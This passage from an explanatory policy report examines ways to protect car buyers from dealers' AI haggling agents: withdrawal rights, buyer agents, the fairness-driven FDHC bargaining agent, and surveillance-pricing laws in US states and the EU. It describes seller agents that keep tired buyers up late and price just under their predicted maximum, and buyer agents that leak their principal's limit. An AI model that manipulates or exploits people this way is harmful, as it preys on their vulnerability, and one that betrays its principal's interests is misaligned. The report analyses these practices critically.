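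Another option is to require the dealer to fix its pricing rule before it sees the buyer's data. This protects the buyer only if the rule ignores those data, because a dealer could commit in advance to charging all buyers 95% of the most it predicts they would pay. A fixed price would prevent this, but it would also end the discounts that let some buyers who would pay less get a car. A cap set in advance, like the one at ZipRecruiter, is a compromise that rules out only the highest prices.

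The effects of limiting data are less predictable, since using fewer kinds of data didn't always help ZipRecruiter's customers. A regulator might let agents use data about what buyers want but forbid data about what they can pay. That would still allow the trades over warranty and delivery while protecting the most a buyer would pay from being discovered. But the two kinds of data overlap, because an agent that learns a buyer needs the car today learns both a preference and a reason the buyer might pay more.

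A right to withdraw works best against pressure. Suppose, as before, that 70% of buyers would accept $8,400 late at night, but only 40% would accept it after a night's sleep. A dealer whose limit is $6,000 gains an average of $1,680 per buyer by keeping them up late. If buyers can return the car the next day, and everyone who would refuse the price by then returns it, the average falls to $960. If the dealer also loses $500 on each returned car, it falls to $810. If, say, 65% of buyers would accept $7,800 both at night and the next day, the dealer would then do better to ask for that price, which averages $1,170.

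Many people with a right to withdraw would keep the car out of inertia. The right also wouldn't help a buyer who would still gladly pay $8,900 the next day, or who still has no other way to get to work. EU consumers already have 14 days to withdraw from most contracts they make at a distance, which would normally cover a car bought by chat but not one signed for at the dealership.

### An agent for the buyer

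A buyer could also use an agent, which wouldn't tire or resent a low offer and could forecast the dealer's moves. It would have to be about as capable as the dealer's agent, because people with weaker agents got worse prices in Project Deal. It would also need records comparable to the dealer's, since even a strong model can only guess at the dealer's moves if it has never seen the dealer's past sales.

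The buyer's agent may be more useful for making dealers compete than for matching a dealer's forecast. Suppose three nearby dealers would accept $6,000, $6,800 and $7,400 for equally good cars. The agent could ask each of them to beat the lowest quote so far. The bidding would stop just below $6,800, when only the dealer with the lowest limit remained. Even if all three knew the buyer would pay $9,000, the price would be the same, because it depends on what the rivals would accept. A person could do this without an agent, but few people want to spend an evening haggling with three dealers.

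This protection fails if there is only one suitable car, if dealers refuse to deal with agents, or if one software agent works for all three dealers and so has no reason to undercut one dealer's price with another's. The buyer's agent can also weaken the buyer's position by revealing the buyer's limit, as many of the models in Liu's benchmark did. If both agents hold out for a better price, the sale can fall through.

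### Agents built to split the gains

A developer can also make fairness part of the agent's goal. Shea and Yu (2024) did this in *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies* for an agent selling a used Honda Accord in a business-school exercise. They called the method FDHC (Fairness-Driven Human-Compatible bargaining). The seller could accept no less than $12,500, and the buyer could pay no more than $13,500. The agent aimed for the egalitarian solution, which makes the smaller of the two gains as large as possible and here is a price of $13,000.

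The training reward accounts for fairness. Each agreement scored the smaller of the two sides' gains, counting only what each gained beyond $100, because people often prefer no deal to a tiny gain. If the seller got less than its fair share, the score became negative. A price of $13,000 scores 400, $13,200 scores 200 and $12,800 scores −200. Strangely, $12,990 scores −390, while $12,600, a much worse deal for the seller, scores 0.

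Fairness also guides the agent's search for its next offer:

1. The agent estimates how much there is to split. At first it uses the price range in the description of the car. Later it uses the gap between its own offer and the buyer's, or its own minimum if the buyer's offer is lower than that.
2. It works out the even split of that amount.
3. GPT-3.5 suggests five offers that a person might make.
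4. The agent looks ahead to where each offer could lead. A network trained on negotiations between copies of the agent scores those positions using the reward above.
5. It makes the offer with the best score, and a language model puts it into words.

None of this required records of people haggling, and the agent doesn't really forecast the buyer's limit. If it has asked for $13,500 and the buyer has offered $12,750, it aims for about $13,125 whether the buyer could pay $13,200 or $15,000.

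In 100 simulated negotiations with a GPT-4 buyer, the two sides' gains differed by $120 on average when FDHC was the seller and by $570 when GPT-4 was. More than half of FDHC's deals split the gains exactly evenly. When FDHC ran without its look-ahead search, the average difference was $360. Shea and Yu then had 30 people each bargain with both sellers, and the average difference was $300 with FDHC and $610 with GPT-4.

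These buyers paid more for the fairer deals, an average of $13,032 to FDHC compared with $12,702 to GPT-4. GPT-4 was a weak seller that kept only about a fifth of the surplus, so the experiment shows that a fairness goal can make a weak seller firmer but doesn't show that it would restrain a strong one.

The results also look somewhat cleaner than they would in use, because Shea and Yu left out conversations in which FDHC's software misread or misstated a price, GPT-4 sold below its minimum, or the person walked away from a profitable deal. People rated FDHC 4.10 out of 5 as a negotiator and GPT-4 3.97, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

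A buyer who can forecast FDHC's moves could exploit its final turn, when it offers the car for just $100 above its minimum, or accepts the buyer's offer if that is higher. This rule guarantees a deal whenever the buyer can pay that much, but a buyer who knew the rule and the number of turns could wait until then and pay $12,600. Shea and Yu acknowledge that somebody could exploit the agent's strategy. A seller that aims to be fair is safe only if the buyer can't predict its concessions or has a reason not to take advantage of them.

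Researchers have since built much stronger bargainers, but Liu, Chen and colleagues rewarded their buyer only for its own share of the surplus. The considerate agents in Anthropic's Project Swap traded books only with other agents. Neither project combined a reward for fairness with an accurate forecast of a person's limit. FDHC would need such a forecast to find the true midpoint, so better prediction could make an agent like it fairer. A dealer would have little reason to use such an agent, but a marketplace could require one.

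### Laws that forbid a practice

Some laws now go beyond requiring disclosure and ban certain uses of personal data or certain kinds of influence. Few of them would stop a car dealer's agent from charging a buyer just under the most that buyer would pay.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Would it reach a dealer's haggling agent? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | In force since February 2025 | Only for manipulation or exploited vulnerability that is likely to cause significant harm |
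| Maryland | In force since 1 October 2026 | No, it covers food |
| Connecticut | Starts on 1 February 2027 | Probably |
| New Jersey | Starts on 1 August 2027 | No, it covers groceries and household goods |
| New York State | Legislature passed it, governor has until 31 December | Probably, if it becomes law |
| New York City | Council passed it on 12 November | Probably, if it takes effect |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Commission proposed it on 11 November | Only if the dealer knows that the buyer is a minor or vulnerable |

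Article 5 bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. It also bans systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. They cover a system's effects as well as its aims, so a dealer could still break the rules if its agent kept tired buyers up until midnight without being told to. It is unclear whether paying an extra $600 for a car counts as significant harm. Simply asking a clear-headed buyer for $8,900 would almost certainly be legal under this article.

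#### American bans on surveillance pricing

American legislators have concentrated on personalised prices. FPF's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026) counts more than 100 state and federal bills that year, three of which had become broad state laws by August. Maryland's governor approved the first of these laws on 28 April (Maryland General Assembly, 2026). It bars large food shops and delivery services from using personal data to charge a shopper more for food that is exempt from sales tax.

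The law's exceptions are wide. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026) lists loyalty programmes, temporary promotions, and prices offered to consumers who agree to provide data in exchange. Shoppers can't sue, and a shop that breaks the law gets 45 days to fix the problem before the attorney general can act. After that, it faces a fine of up to $10,000 per violation, or up to $25,000 for a repeat.

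New Jersey's ban covers a wider range of goods, including pet food and cleaning products, and lets shoppers sue for triple damages. It applies even if an algorithm only recommends the price, so it would cover an employee who reads a forecast from a screen and names the price in person. FPF says it is unclear how a court would calculate a shopper's loss. As at ZipRecruiter, the amount could depend heavily on which single price the court used for comparison.

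Connecticut's law matters more for haggling. The governor signed it on 4 June, according to EPIC's *Connecticut Is Second State to Enact Surveillance Pricing Ban* (2026). It bans retailers of physical goods from using personal data they collected through technology to set customised prices. A car is a physical good, and a chat log is personal data collected through technology, so the law, read literally, could forbid a seller's agent from raising its price because a buyer replied quickly, and perhaps even from adjusting it in response to a counteroffer.

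The law makes an exception for discounts, such as those meant to attract a new customer, but the retailer has to post the discount and its terms prominently. A private concession in a chat probably would not qualify. It is very unlikely that legislators meant to ban online haggling, but no court has yet decided whether they did. Only the attorney general can enforce the law.

New York's legislature went further in June by passing the One Fair Price Act, which would bar businesses from setting individual prices using data such as purchase history, location or income, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026). New York City's council then passed its own ban, which covers goods and services generally, as Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing* reports. Both measures could face the same free-speech challenge as the state's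 limit on rent-setting software.

Other attempts have failed. California's bill passed both houses, but Gizmodo's *California’s Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom’s Desk* reports that it ran out of time for a final vote. Colorado's governor vetoed a bill that would have covered wages as well as prices, according to the software company ManageEngine (2026).

A complete ban also hurts some buyers by ruling out personalised discounts for people who couldn't afford the usual price. Maryland's ban still allows these discounts in food shops because it covers only higher prices. Such a rule needs a usual price for comparison. A shelf label provides one, but it is hard to set one for cars when each sells for a different amount.

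#### The EU's proposal

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Article 13 of the proposal forbids personalised prices based on profiling if they are reasonably likely to cause harm and the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. The trader doesn't have to collect extra data to find out (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026), and this narrows the ban.

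This knowledge test favors dealers who use a forecasting agent. A model can predict that a buyer has a 70% chance of accepting $8,900 without recording that the buyer's car broke down this morning or that they are grieving. The dealer then profits from the buyer's situation without knowing about it. An agent that recorded its reasons would expose the dealer to more legal risk than one that produced only a number.

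The proposal's general test of vulnerability includes a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. The buyer with the broken-down car might not meet it, since their judgement is fine but they have no other way to get a car this week. Charging this buyer $9,000 is exploitation by Wertheimer's standard, but the proposal might allow it. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, argues that vulnerability online depends on the situation, and that exhaustion or money trouble can change how anybody responds to pressure.

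The proposal would do more to limit manipulation. Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, and a separate list would ban ten specific tricks. Domínguez de Olazábal mentions that one of these is repeatedly trying to make people reverse a decision. Depending on the final wording, that could affect an agent that keeps sending new offers after a buyer has said no, as people do in ordinary haggling.

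The proposal also includes rules on AI agents that act for consumers. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal will protect people well in dealings with AI agents or against personalised prices. The European consumer organisation BEUC had asked for more in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), including a general ban, with exceptions, on prices based on tracking or profiling.

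The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for some infringements that affect several countries. But the European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, and the rules wouldn't apply until 12 months after the act enters into force. Even if Parliament and the governments agreed during 2027, car buyers couldn't rely on the rules before 2028.
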